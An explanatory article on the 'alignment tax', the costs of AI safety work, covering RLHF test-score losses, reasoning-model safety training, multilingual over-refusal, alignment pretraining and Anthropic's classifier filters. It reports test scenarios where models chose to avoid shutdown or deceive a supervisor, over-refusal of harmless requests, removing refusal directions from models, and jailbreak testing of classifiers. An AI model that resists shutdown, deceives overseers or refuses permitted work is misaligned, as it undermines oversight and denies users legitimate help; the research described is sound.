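# What safety costs an AI developer: lost performance, delay, compute, staff and withheld features

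## The five kinds of safety cost and how each is measured

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned or safe, compared with building and selling the same system without that work. An aligned system is one that tries to do what people want. According to *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, researchers use the term for added developer time, extra computing power and weaker performance as well as financial cost. The size of the tax matters because AI developers compete, and a company with a higher safety tax may lose customers to one with a lower tax.

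### How a company makes and sells a language model

Most of the costs arise with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn these models into chatbots and coding assistants. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and involves stages that often overlap.

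Staff first collect and clean the training data. The developer can start safety work here by removing text that contains dangerous knowledge. Pretraining then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model using billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to help anyone. Filtering the data is a promising safeguard but awkward to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists experiments of this kind as expensive, error prone and slow to give results.

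The developer then fine-tunes the base model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Much safety training happens at this stage, mixed in with training that makes the model more useful.

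Next the developer builds a product around the model and tests it. The product may include a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. After release, every request requires a run of the model, called inference, which uses computing power, or "compute". The developer also continues to monitor use and update the product. Developers therefore put safeguards at nearly every stage, each with its own cost. They layer them deliberately so that one can fail without disaster, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this by its usual name, defence-in-depth.

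### Where the term came from

The idea slightly predates the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities like a person's) would take longer to build than an unaligned one. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One is reckless and takes every shortcut, while the other hurries but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. He claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50 per cent more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one would normally take at least three, and if the reckless one takes ten, the careful one would normally take at least twelve.

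Most of his support comes from other branches of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more checking than a machine that a mechanic can reach. He also lists what would take the extra time: adding components for monitoring, running longer tests, getting approval from more people for each change, and turning down quick solutions. He offers the 50 per cent as a sensible working assumption, and none of this evidence measures it. The figure also concerns a future system that has to work the first time. A company can correct a chatbot after release, so applying the figure to present products would need further argument.

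The term *alignment tax* comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Wiktionary's earliest recorded use is his talk at a conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Rohin Shah's summary of the talk in the Alignment Newsletter gives two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading the people who run AI projects to care about alignment or getting them to sign agreements under which they all bear the cost. The other is to reduce it through research, either by improving the kinds of algorithm people already know how to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that perform best.

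Christiano defined the alignment tax more narrowly than people commonly use the term today. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape*, the post presenting Christiano's talk, Shah pointed out that the tax applied to alignment and not to competence. A filter that stops a customer from getting help with a weapon arguably falls outside it too, since the model behind the filter may be trying to do exactly what its user wants. The developer still pays for the filter out of the same budget.

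### From three costs to five

Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He led OpenAI's safety team at the time, according to *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a post of excerpts dated 6 January 2023 on LessWrong.

Leike's performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. His development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. He put the development cost of InstructGPT, OpenAI's first language model trained on human feedback for general use, at perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of that of GPT-3, the model it was built on, and called this a "pretty rough" guess. His time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. In that time, developers must collect prompts and example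 answers, train on them, collect comparisons, train the scoring model, train against it and evaluate the outcome, in that order, and debug each step. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time he wrote, the company could get a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect this trend to keep the time short for future models, since at some point the existing techniques will stop working on more capable ones.

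Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already drawn similar distinctions for competition between AI systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if it arrives no later or only slightly later. Which kind decides the outcome depends on the contest. If the first project to reach some level of ability gains a decisive lead, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In a slow economic competition over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters.

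Some costs fit badly into either scheme. A classifier that reads every message may leave the model's answers and test scores unchanged, but the developer pays to run it on every request. Kokotajlo puts this under "cost", together with the expense of building the system, although the running cost grows with use and the building cost largely does not. Leike's "development tax" covers only the work of aligning the model.

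The other cost that doesn't fit is a withheld feature, an ability that the model has but customers cannot buy. Leike counts this as lost performance, citing DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. That is right from the customer's side, but the developer still has the ability. It can use the feature internally or sell it to selected clients, and it can lift the restriction in a day, whereas it cannot reverse a performance loss that quickly. Counting each of the two costs that don't fit as its own category gives five in total.

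| Cost | What it consists of | How to measure it | Leike's term | Kokotajlo's term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance loss | A fall in what the model can do, on tests or in use | Drop in test score, or extra compute needed to make up for it | Performance | Performance |
| Delay | Calendar time by which safety work puts off training, internal use or release | Days or months against the date without that work | Time to deployment | Date |
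| Development cost | Compute, staff and data spent on safety before release | Money, chip-hours, number of staff | Development | Cost |
| Operating cost | Filters, monitoring and other measures at each use | Percentage added to the compute per request; added waiting time | None | Cost |
| Withheld feature | An ability the developer blocks, restricts or does not sell | Lost sales | Performance | None |

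This definition of delay is narrower than Leike's. Some of the nine months between GPT-3 and its aligned successor went into making the model useful enough to sell, time the company would have spent anyway. Safety work that runs alongside other work may add no delay.

### Turning lost performance into compute

A drop of three points on a test is hard to compare with a salary bill. Leike proposed a conversion. Suppose the baseline reaches performance Z on some capability, and the safer model reaches only Z′. The developer can often recover the difference by spending more compute at the time of use. If the safer model needs T per cent more compute to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T per cent. With C for the compute of an ordinary run and C′ for the compute that restores performance Z:

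T = 100 × (C′ − C) / C

The simplest way to use the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers to the same request and a person or a scoring model keeps the best one. If the safer model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the baseline, the developer has to generate two answers instead of one, and the tax is 100 per cent.

Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, for which he multiplies 4 by 10 per cent to get a tax of 40 per cent. That is correct only if the developer generates one answer for every task, then discards the inadequate tenth and generates four new answers for each of those tasks, so that a hundred tasks take 140 answers. If the first answer is kept as one of the four, or if the developer knows in advance which tasks are hard, a hundred tasks take 130 answers (90 single answers plus 10 sets of four), and the tax is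 30 per cent. In general, the tax for best-of-n on a fraction f of tasks is f × (n − 1), or f × n when the first attempt is discarded. Both formulas leave out the compute for judging the answers, which is small if the scoring model is small.

The formula gives a separate figure for each capability, so a model can have a 50 per cent tax on mathematics and none on translation. It fails when extra attempts do not help. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, no value of T will produce an answer. The same is true of a feature the developer has switched off, which is one more reason to count withheld features separately.

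Leike thought that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch supplier easily, though this was a judgement, not a finding. Whether a developer can bear a tax also depends on what it applies to. In his example, AI systems do alignment research for the next model, at a compute cost of 1 per cent of that model's development. A 1,000 per cent tax on the research would raise its cost to 11 per cent of development, which a company might well accept, but the same rate on its main product would ruin it.

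### One-off costs and costs that grow with use

A hypothetical developer answers a billion requests a month. Each request costs it 1 cent in compute and brings in 2 cents. Before release, it spent $12 million on safety research, data and testing. Its filters add 10 per cent to the compute cost of each request, or $1 million a month.

After a year the filters have cost as much as all the work before release. If the number of requests grows tenfold, the development cost is still $12 million, but spread over a year's requests it falls from 0.1 cents each to 0.01. The filters still cost 0.1 cents per request, which now comes to $10 million a month, so they overtake the development cost in the sixth week. Performance loss, expressed as extra compute, also grows with the number of requests. Development cost does not, which is consistent with Leike's experience. He thought most of the cost of aligning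 InstructGPT was independent of the size of the model, though companies tend to spend more on aligning a larger model because more is at stake.

Delay is partly a one-off cost. If a successor replaces the model on a fixed date, a developer that releases a month late loses a month's margin, which is $9 million at the original volume and $90 million at the higher one. If the successor also slips by a month, much of the income is delayed rather than lost, and the damage depends on what customers did in the meantime.

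### The missing baseline

Each of these calculations compares a real product with a version that was never sold. The invented developer's margin without filters is known because its figures are made up. A real company rarely releases its model both with and without safeguards, so it has to estimate what the version without them would have earned and when it would have been ready. Outsiders know even less, because companies disclose little about how they develop and safeguard their most advanced models. Comparisons between companies are a poor substitute. Leike observed that image generators with fewer restrictions than DALL·E 2 were more widely adopted, but noted that the products also differed in several other ways.

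Performance loss is the easiest of the five to measure, because a developer can run the same tests before and after a safety measure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made an even cleaner comparison, because their safety measure was only a prompt that they could add or remove without changing the model. The prompt contained 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On Python programming tests, it made small models clearly worse, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did somewhat better with it. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered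 scores slightly at every model size. Formatting details changed the scores on that test far more than the prompt did, so a small measured tax may reflect the test more than the safety measure. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

The same change to a model can look like a loss on one test and a gain on another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compared models at two settings of an add-on that strengthens alignment. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving from the zero setting to the stronger one cut the score on school mathematics problems from 82.22 to 65.50 but raised the score on a truthfulness test from 56.37 to 61.05. Averaging the two scores would hide the fact that they moved in opposite directions.

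The measured cost of safety also depends on which model is the baseline. Fine-tuning with human feedback came out of alignment research, yet most of OpenAI's customers preferred the fine-tuned model to the raw base model. When safety or alignment work makes a product better or cheaper, as it did here, the result is called a negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* relies largely on this example, arguing that all the leading developers use human feedback, probably because their products would not be competitive without it.

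A commenter on that post objected that the comparison understates the cost of safety work. Human feedback trains a model to be helpful and to avoid harm in one process. The commenter expected that a model whose raters rewarded only helpfulness would perform as well or perhaps better, since users often complain about refusals. Compared with this helpful-only model, the part of the training that concerns harm would carry a positive tax. Another commenter argued that alignment work is a cost even when it improves the model, if the same money would have bought more ability elsewhere. The post's defenders replied that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. Nobody in the exchange had measurements of the helpful-only model to settle the question, and customers cannot provide them because that model is not on sale.

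## Lower test scores after safety training: from InstructGPT to reasoning models

The early evidence on performance loss comes from developers' own tests. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors write answers to prompts, many of them from its customers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. It then trained a scoring model on the contractors' rankings of alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and used that model to train GPT-3 further through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

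### What InstructGPT lost and how OpenAI repaired it

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran GPT-3 and its fine-tuned successors on the same public tests. After reinforcement learning, the largest model (175 billion parameters) did worse at reading comprehension, translation and common-sense completion. They called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models.

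| Test (175-billion-parameter model) | GPT-3 | After human feedback | After human feedback mixed with pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2: finding answers in a passage, or recognising that there is none | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP: reading questions that need counting or comparison | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the sensible continuation of a story | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

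These scores come from prompts that included a few worked examples. Some other scores rose. The same model's score on a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage rose from 61.4 to 71.1 per cent.

The last column of the table shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI kept feeding the model ordinary text of the kind it had seen in pretraining, and rewarded it for still predicting that text well. In symbols, training maximised

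E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the scoring model's rating. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability it assigned after the imitation step. The β term penalises the model for drifting from that starting point. In the γ term, z is a passage of pretraining text.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β alone. On a small model, even 100 times the usual value did not restore the scores, and the ratings from the scoring model dropped sharply. The formula suggests that the scores did not recover because the β term covers only answers to customers' prompts. Very few customers were asking for the short extracted answers that SQuADv2 requires, so the model could change a great deal on such tasks without penalty.

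Mixing in pretraining data recovered only part of the lost performance. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in the data raised it only to 15.2. It also doubled the training time. Even so, the final fine-tuning runs for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, though this leaves out the contractors and the experiments along the way.

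### Why people preferred the model with the lower scores

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The public tests mostly measured tasks that made up a small share of customer use. Classification and question answering accounted for about 18 per cent of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57 per cent. A customer who wanted a product description would not notice a lower SQuADv2 score, but one who ran a translation service on the version without the repair would probably notice the drop in performance.

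Paid contractors made these comparisons by guessing what the customer had meant. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with contractors who had produced no training data, and with prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. This suggests that the model had not merely learned one group's taste, but customers themselves did not judge the answers.

InstructGPT's lower test scores also provide little evidence of how much performance a model loses when it is trained to refuse requests, because they came from training it to follow instructions. During training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. The finished model generally did what it was told, and when asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

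### Small models lost, large ones gained

Anthropic's experiments, published a month later, did include refusals. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked one set of workers to pick the more helpful answer and another to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. They trained models of many sizes on both kinds of data and averaged the scores on seven standard tests. Small models scored lower after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. The researchers concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

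Programming showed the same split between small and large models, although the feedback contained almost no code. Large models improved modestly, and a good prompt helped the raw model slightly more than the training did. Askell and colleagues had already found that their prompt hurt small models more than large ones, so the pattern does not depend on one technique.

Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models forget less when they learn something new, and found that they also handle conflicting goals better. When the researchers made harmlessness examples count ten times as much in training scoring models, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent for one with 52 billion.

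Part of the pattern has less flattering explanations. Anthropic had collected its feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the training examples resembled what the large models already wrote. The layout of the multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones.

In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, the largest model lost the most on SQuADv2, DROP and translation when trained without the pretraining mix. Its SQuADv2 score fell about 18 points, compared with 10 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 11 for the smallest. The two companies used different tests and procedures (Anthropic skipped the imitation step), so their results don't flatly contradict each other. But they do rule out a simple rule that a large enough model loses no performance.

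### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers make one by training an existing chatbot further on hard problems, and OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of safety training done after this further training. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

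They did this separately with two sets of refusals. In *SafeChain*, the model reasons at length about why it should decline. In *DirectRefusal*, which they made, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics, a broader mathematics test and graduate-level science questions, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 prompts new to the model.

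| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training made the model far more willing to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal fixed this almost completely, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. This large performance loss came from only about ten minutes of safety training on eight high-end chips.

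The measured loss depends on the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax against the reasoning model just before safety training, and on that basis SafeChain lowers the score by 7 points. Compared with the original chatbot, the SafeChain version scores 15.5 points higher. A company deciding whether to add a safety stage needs the first figure, but a customer upgrading from the original chatbot will experience only the 15.5-point gain.

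Two other reasoning models built on the same chatbot gave mixed results with SafeChain. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1 point on the science test, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the first model lost so little because R1 had generated the SafeChain data, so the text was close to what the model already produced.

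I trust the direction of these results more than their exact size. The competition mathematics test has 30 problems, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent under SafeChain is a difference of three problems. The harm measure is also crude. Huang and colleagues give "what is the f word in spanish?" as an example of a harmful question and count a correct answer as a safety failure. Some of DirectRefusal's apparent safety may therefore be over-caution, which neither of their measures would detect.

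Huang and colleagues also taught the refusals by imitation only, and they leave open whether their result would carry over to reinforcement learning like that used for R1. DeepSeek describes the final stage of R1's training as reinforcement learning that improves helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. Researchers have since tried several ways to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and another got a better trade-off by using shorter reasoning in the safety data. The second result makes it hard to attribute DirectRefusal's damage to brevity alone, and repeating one fixed sentence 1,000 times may do more harm than brevity does.

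### Why later training overwrites earlier abilities

A neural network keeps all its abilities in one set of parameters. Each training step changes those parameters to reduce the error on the current examples. If the examples are all refusals, nothing in them measures the effect on algebra, but the step still changes some parameters that algebra depends on. The model can get worse at algebra as a result, and the refusal examples won't correct the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

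OpenAI's pretraining mix counters forgetting by continuing to train the model on pretraining data during safety training. Model merging, a cruder method, averages the parameters from before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging did best in one comparison of remedies, though a slight loss in performance remained.

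Sun and colleagues tried to remove the interference at its source. Nobody can feed the tax as they define it, the drop in general test scores, directly into training, so they use a stand-in. They take a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers and calculate the gradient for each kind. These gradients mark the directions in which a change would affect those abilities. Before each safety step, the method subtracts the part of the safety gradient g that lies along the marked directions:

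g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the marked directions. Suppose a model had only two parameters, the safety gradient was (3, 4), and helpfulness depended only on the first parameter. The method would change the gradient to (0, 4). To a first approximation, helpfulness then stays put. Safety still improves, but more slowly: the gain per step is proportional to 4² = 16 instead of 3² + 4² = 25. The guarantee holds only for small steps, so the method recalculates the marked directions every few steps as the parameters move.

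Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 10,000 safety examples. Its score for resisting harmful requests, on the StrongReject test, rose from 44.8 to 90.5, while its score for following detailed instructions fell from 64.3 to 57.3. With the projection, the instruction score was 63.0 and the StrongReject score was 87.4. The projection barely reduced an 8-point drop on a test of robustness to altered wording, probably because neither set of reference examples had much to do with that skill.

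The projection raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. With general data mixed in, training took over four hours and the safety training was much weaker, with a StrongReject score of only 70.4.

Their headline result is that the projection raised the "average performance gain" from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent when imitation was followed by training on preferred and rejected answers. That number averages the percentage changes on ten tests, some of safety and some of ability, so it doesn't measure how much ability safety training removes. Most of the increase, about 7.5 of the 8.8 points, comes from one test of obscure facts on which the model's score went from 0.53 to 3.03 per cent. Large percentage changes in such a small score move the average a lot but would hardly matter to a customer.

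In the same experiments, the drop in instruction score depended heavily on the training method. With identical safety data in that two-stage setup, ordinary training cut Qwen's score from 64.3 to 51.9. LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, cut it to 29.4. The projection held it at 64.0. The drop showed no clear pattern with model size. After imitation training, the instruction score fell by 5.4 points in a model with half a billion parameters, 3.3 in one with 3 billion and 7.0 in one with 7 billion.

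Sun and colleagues don't claim that forgetting explains the whole safety tax. Poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals also contribute. They started with a finished chatbot, so they measured the performance lost to additional safety training, not to whatever Alibaba had already done.

### The cost in other languages

Ordinary maths and reading tests seldom trigger a model's safety behaviour, so they can miss some of what users lose. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used harmless questions that sound dangerous, like how to kill a frozen computer program. It drew 100 questions per language from each of three collections, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

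As a baseline, Yoon and colleagues used versions of the four open models they tested with the refusals removed, because the developers had not released matching versions without safety training. Earlier research had traced refusal largely to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the parameters gives a model that seldom refuses and keeps most of its other abilities. GPT-5-mini then compared the two versions' answers, and the safety cost was the share of comparisons in which it rated the answer from the version without refusals as more helpful.

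Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had a higher safety cost in the other languages than in English, and Llama-3.3-70B showed smaller differences. Several languages had both weaker protection against harmful requests and a greater loss of helpfulness. Refusals explained most of the cost on the hardest collection of questions. The other two collections showed a cost that counting refusals would miss. On these, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than the altered ones, but their answers still lost many comparisons, mainly because they were less practical and covered less.

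Yoon and colleagues checked whether removing refusals had damaged performance in some languages more than in others. On harmless tasks, the gap in general ability between the two versions differed little from language to language. They also fine-tuned their own matched pair from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Both versions trained on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, and one also got 20,000 ordinary examples while the other got 20,000 English safety examples.

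| Language | Safety cost, matched pair (%) | Safety cost, refusals removed from Qwen3-32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

The two methods agree fairly well except on Chinese, which gives some support for the substitute baseline. But in both columns English users lose the most help, the reverse of the paper's main finding. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3's safety training barely taking effect outside English, so that other users lose less help but also get less protection. That is plausible, particularly for the matched pair, whose safety data was all in English. Still, their cleanest experiment supports the method without confirming that non-English speakers generally lose more help. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 comparisons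 each and mostly agreed with the automatic judge, though one person per language is a limited check.

### Safety work before fine-tuning

If later training overwrites earlier abilities, a developer could put some of the safety work into pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one version, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a supervisor. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the added documents. On questions from sources that the added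 documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

Filtering out text about AI helped less, reducing the first figure only to 31 per cent. The added documents still helped after ordinary fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the standard model chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the added documents.

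Average scores across seven common tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this minimal. It is much smaller than the 31-point drop from DirectRefusal but not obviously small next to the 7-point drop from SafeChain, and a developer competing for a lead of a few points might not consider it minimal. The benefit is also uncertain, because choosing the better of two written options is very different from behaving well when given real tools. A developer could try the method without repeating the whole training run, since adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

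### Open models and products on sale

The 2025 and 2026 studies described here all used open models or models the researchers trained themselves, because retraining a model or removing its refusals requires access to its parameters. Yoon and colleagues say they cannot apply their comparison to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic published before-and-after scores in 2022, for models far weaker than the ones they sell now.

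The losses measured in academic studies may well be larger than those in commercial products. A company can spend months adjusting its data and mixing safety with other training, whereas Huang and colleagues added safety training to a finished model in minutes. Mixing also makes the loss harder to define, even for the company. If one training stage teaches reasoning, helpfulness and refusal together, as DeepSeek describes for R1, no earlier version of the model lacks only the safety training. The developer would have to pay to run the stage again without the safety examples, producing a model it never intended to release.

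## The running cost of filters and monitoring: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The cost of a filter that runs alongside a model is easier to measure than the cost of safety training, because the developer can switch the filter off and compare without changing the model. Besides adding to operating costs, a filter stops some legitimate customers from getting an answer. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described in 2025 and followed with a much cheaper one in 2026.

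### How the filter works

Anthropic's staff begin with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the rules on what to allow essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

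A helpful-only Claude model then writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Anthropic discards accidental refusals, translates and paraphrases the examples for variety, and adds simulated attacks. It also mixes in harmless text from contractors.

Anthropic uses these examples to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the customer's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while the main model is writing it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Customers can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check on the finished text. But a single mistaken estimate above the threshold is enough to cause a false refusal.

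### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype for strength, with classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers called impractically high.

For the improved classifiers, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a much longer list of harmless content and reset the thresholds. In automated tests, the new classifiers blocked over 95 per cent of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14 per cent for the same Claude model with only its safety training. They added 23.7 per cent to the compute for running the model and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points.

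The 23.7 per cent is an estimate based on the cost per token for a sample of real queries and an efficient set-up. The 0.38 points represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.55. That filter covered only chemical weapons, and a version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. Chemistry questions were affected more than average.

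Developers also partly choose the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues capped false refusals on sets of test prompts at 0.5 to 5 per cent, depending on the set, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. Stricter caps would have let more attacks through.

They concluded that the system was viable for commercial use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the same two costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Several people worked on both papers.

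### What made the successor cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange. The old output classifier judged answers without the question, although some answers can be recognised as harmful only alongside it. With the new classifier, testers found serious weaknesses at half the previous rate, but filtering took 50 per cent more compute.

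The compute savings began with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check, not a refusal. The method is older than language models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns similar filters for Google's models, a 2001 system for detecting objects in images used a first layer that needed little compute to discard most cases.

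If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs c, and a fraction e of exchanges goes on to the second check, then the average cost per exchange is

c + e × 1

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to the second stage. It used about a third as much compute per check as the second-stage classifier, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so the obvious next step was to replace it with something that used almost no compute.

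While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ turns the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that on an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many. With a probe as the first stage, c is close to zero. About 5.5 per cent of exchanges go on to the second stage, so the average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold saving they report.

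A naive probe would raise many false alarms, so they average its scores over 16 tokens, and one odd word cannot trigger it. Training raises another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 per cent on those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by

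exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens s, and τ is a setting, here 1. Suppose an exchange had only two positions, an innocent opening that scored −4 and a later passage that scored 2. The opening would get a weight of about 0.25 per cent, so the probe could go on rating it harmless.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, and together they do better than either alone. The table compares the systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

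| System | Compute for filtering (separate classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused (%) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.0051 |

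According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to compute and refuses 87 per cent less than the original. The 87 per cent figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, which came from different traffic and a different classifier. In the table, the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, so the final design cut refusals by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

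The 1 per cent figure applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4. The same filter would add about 5 per cent to the cost of running a model that is a fifth as expensive.

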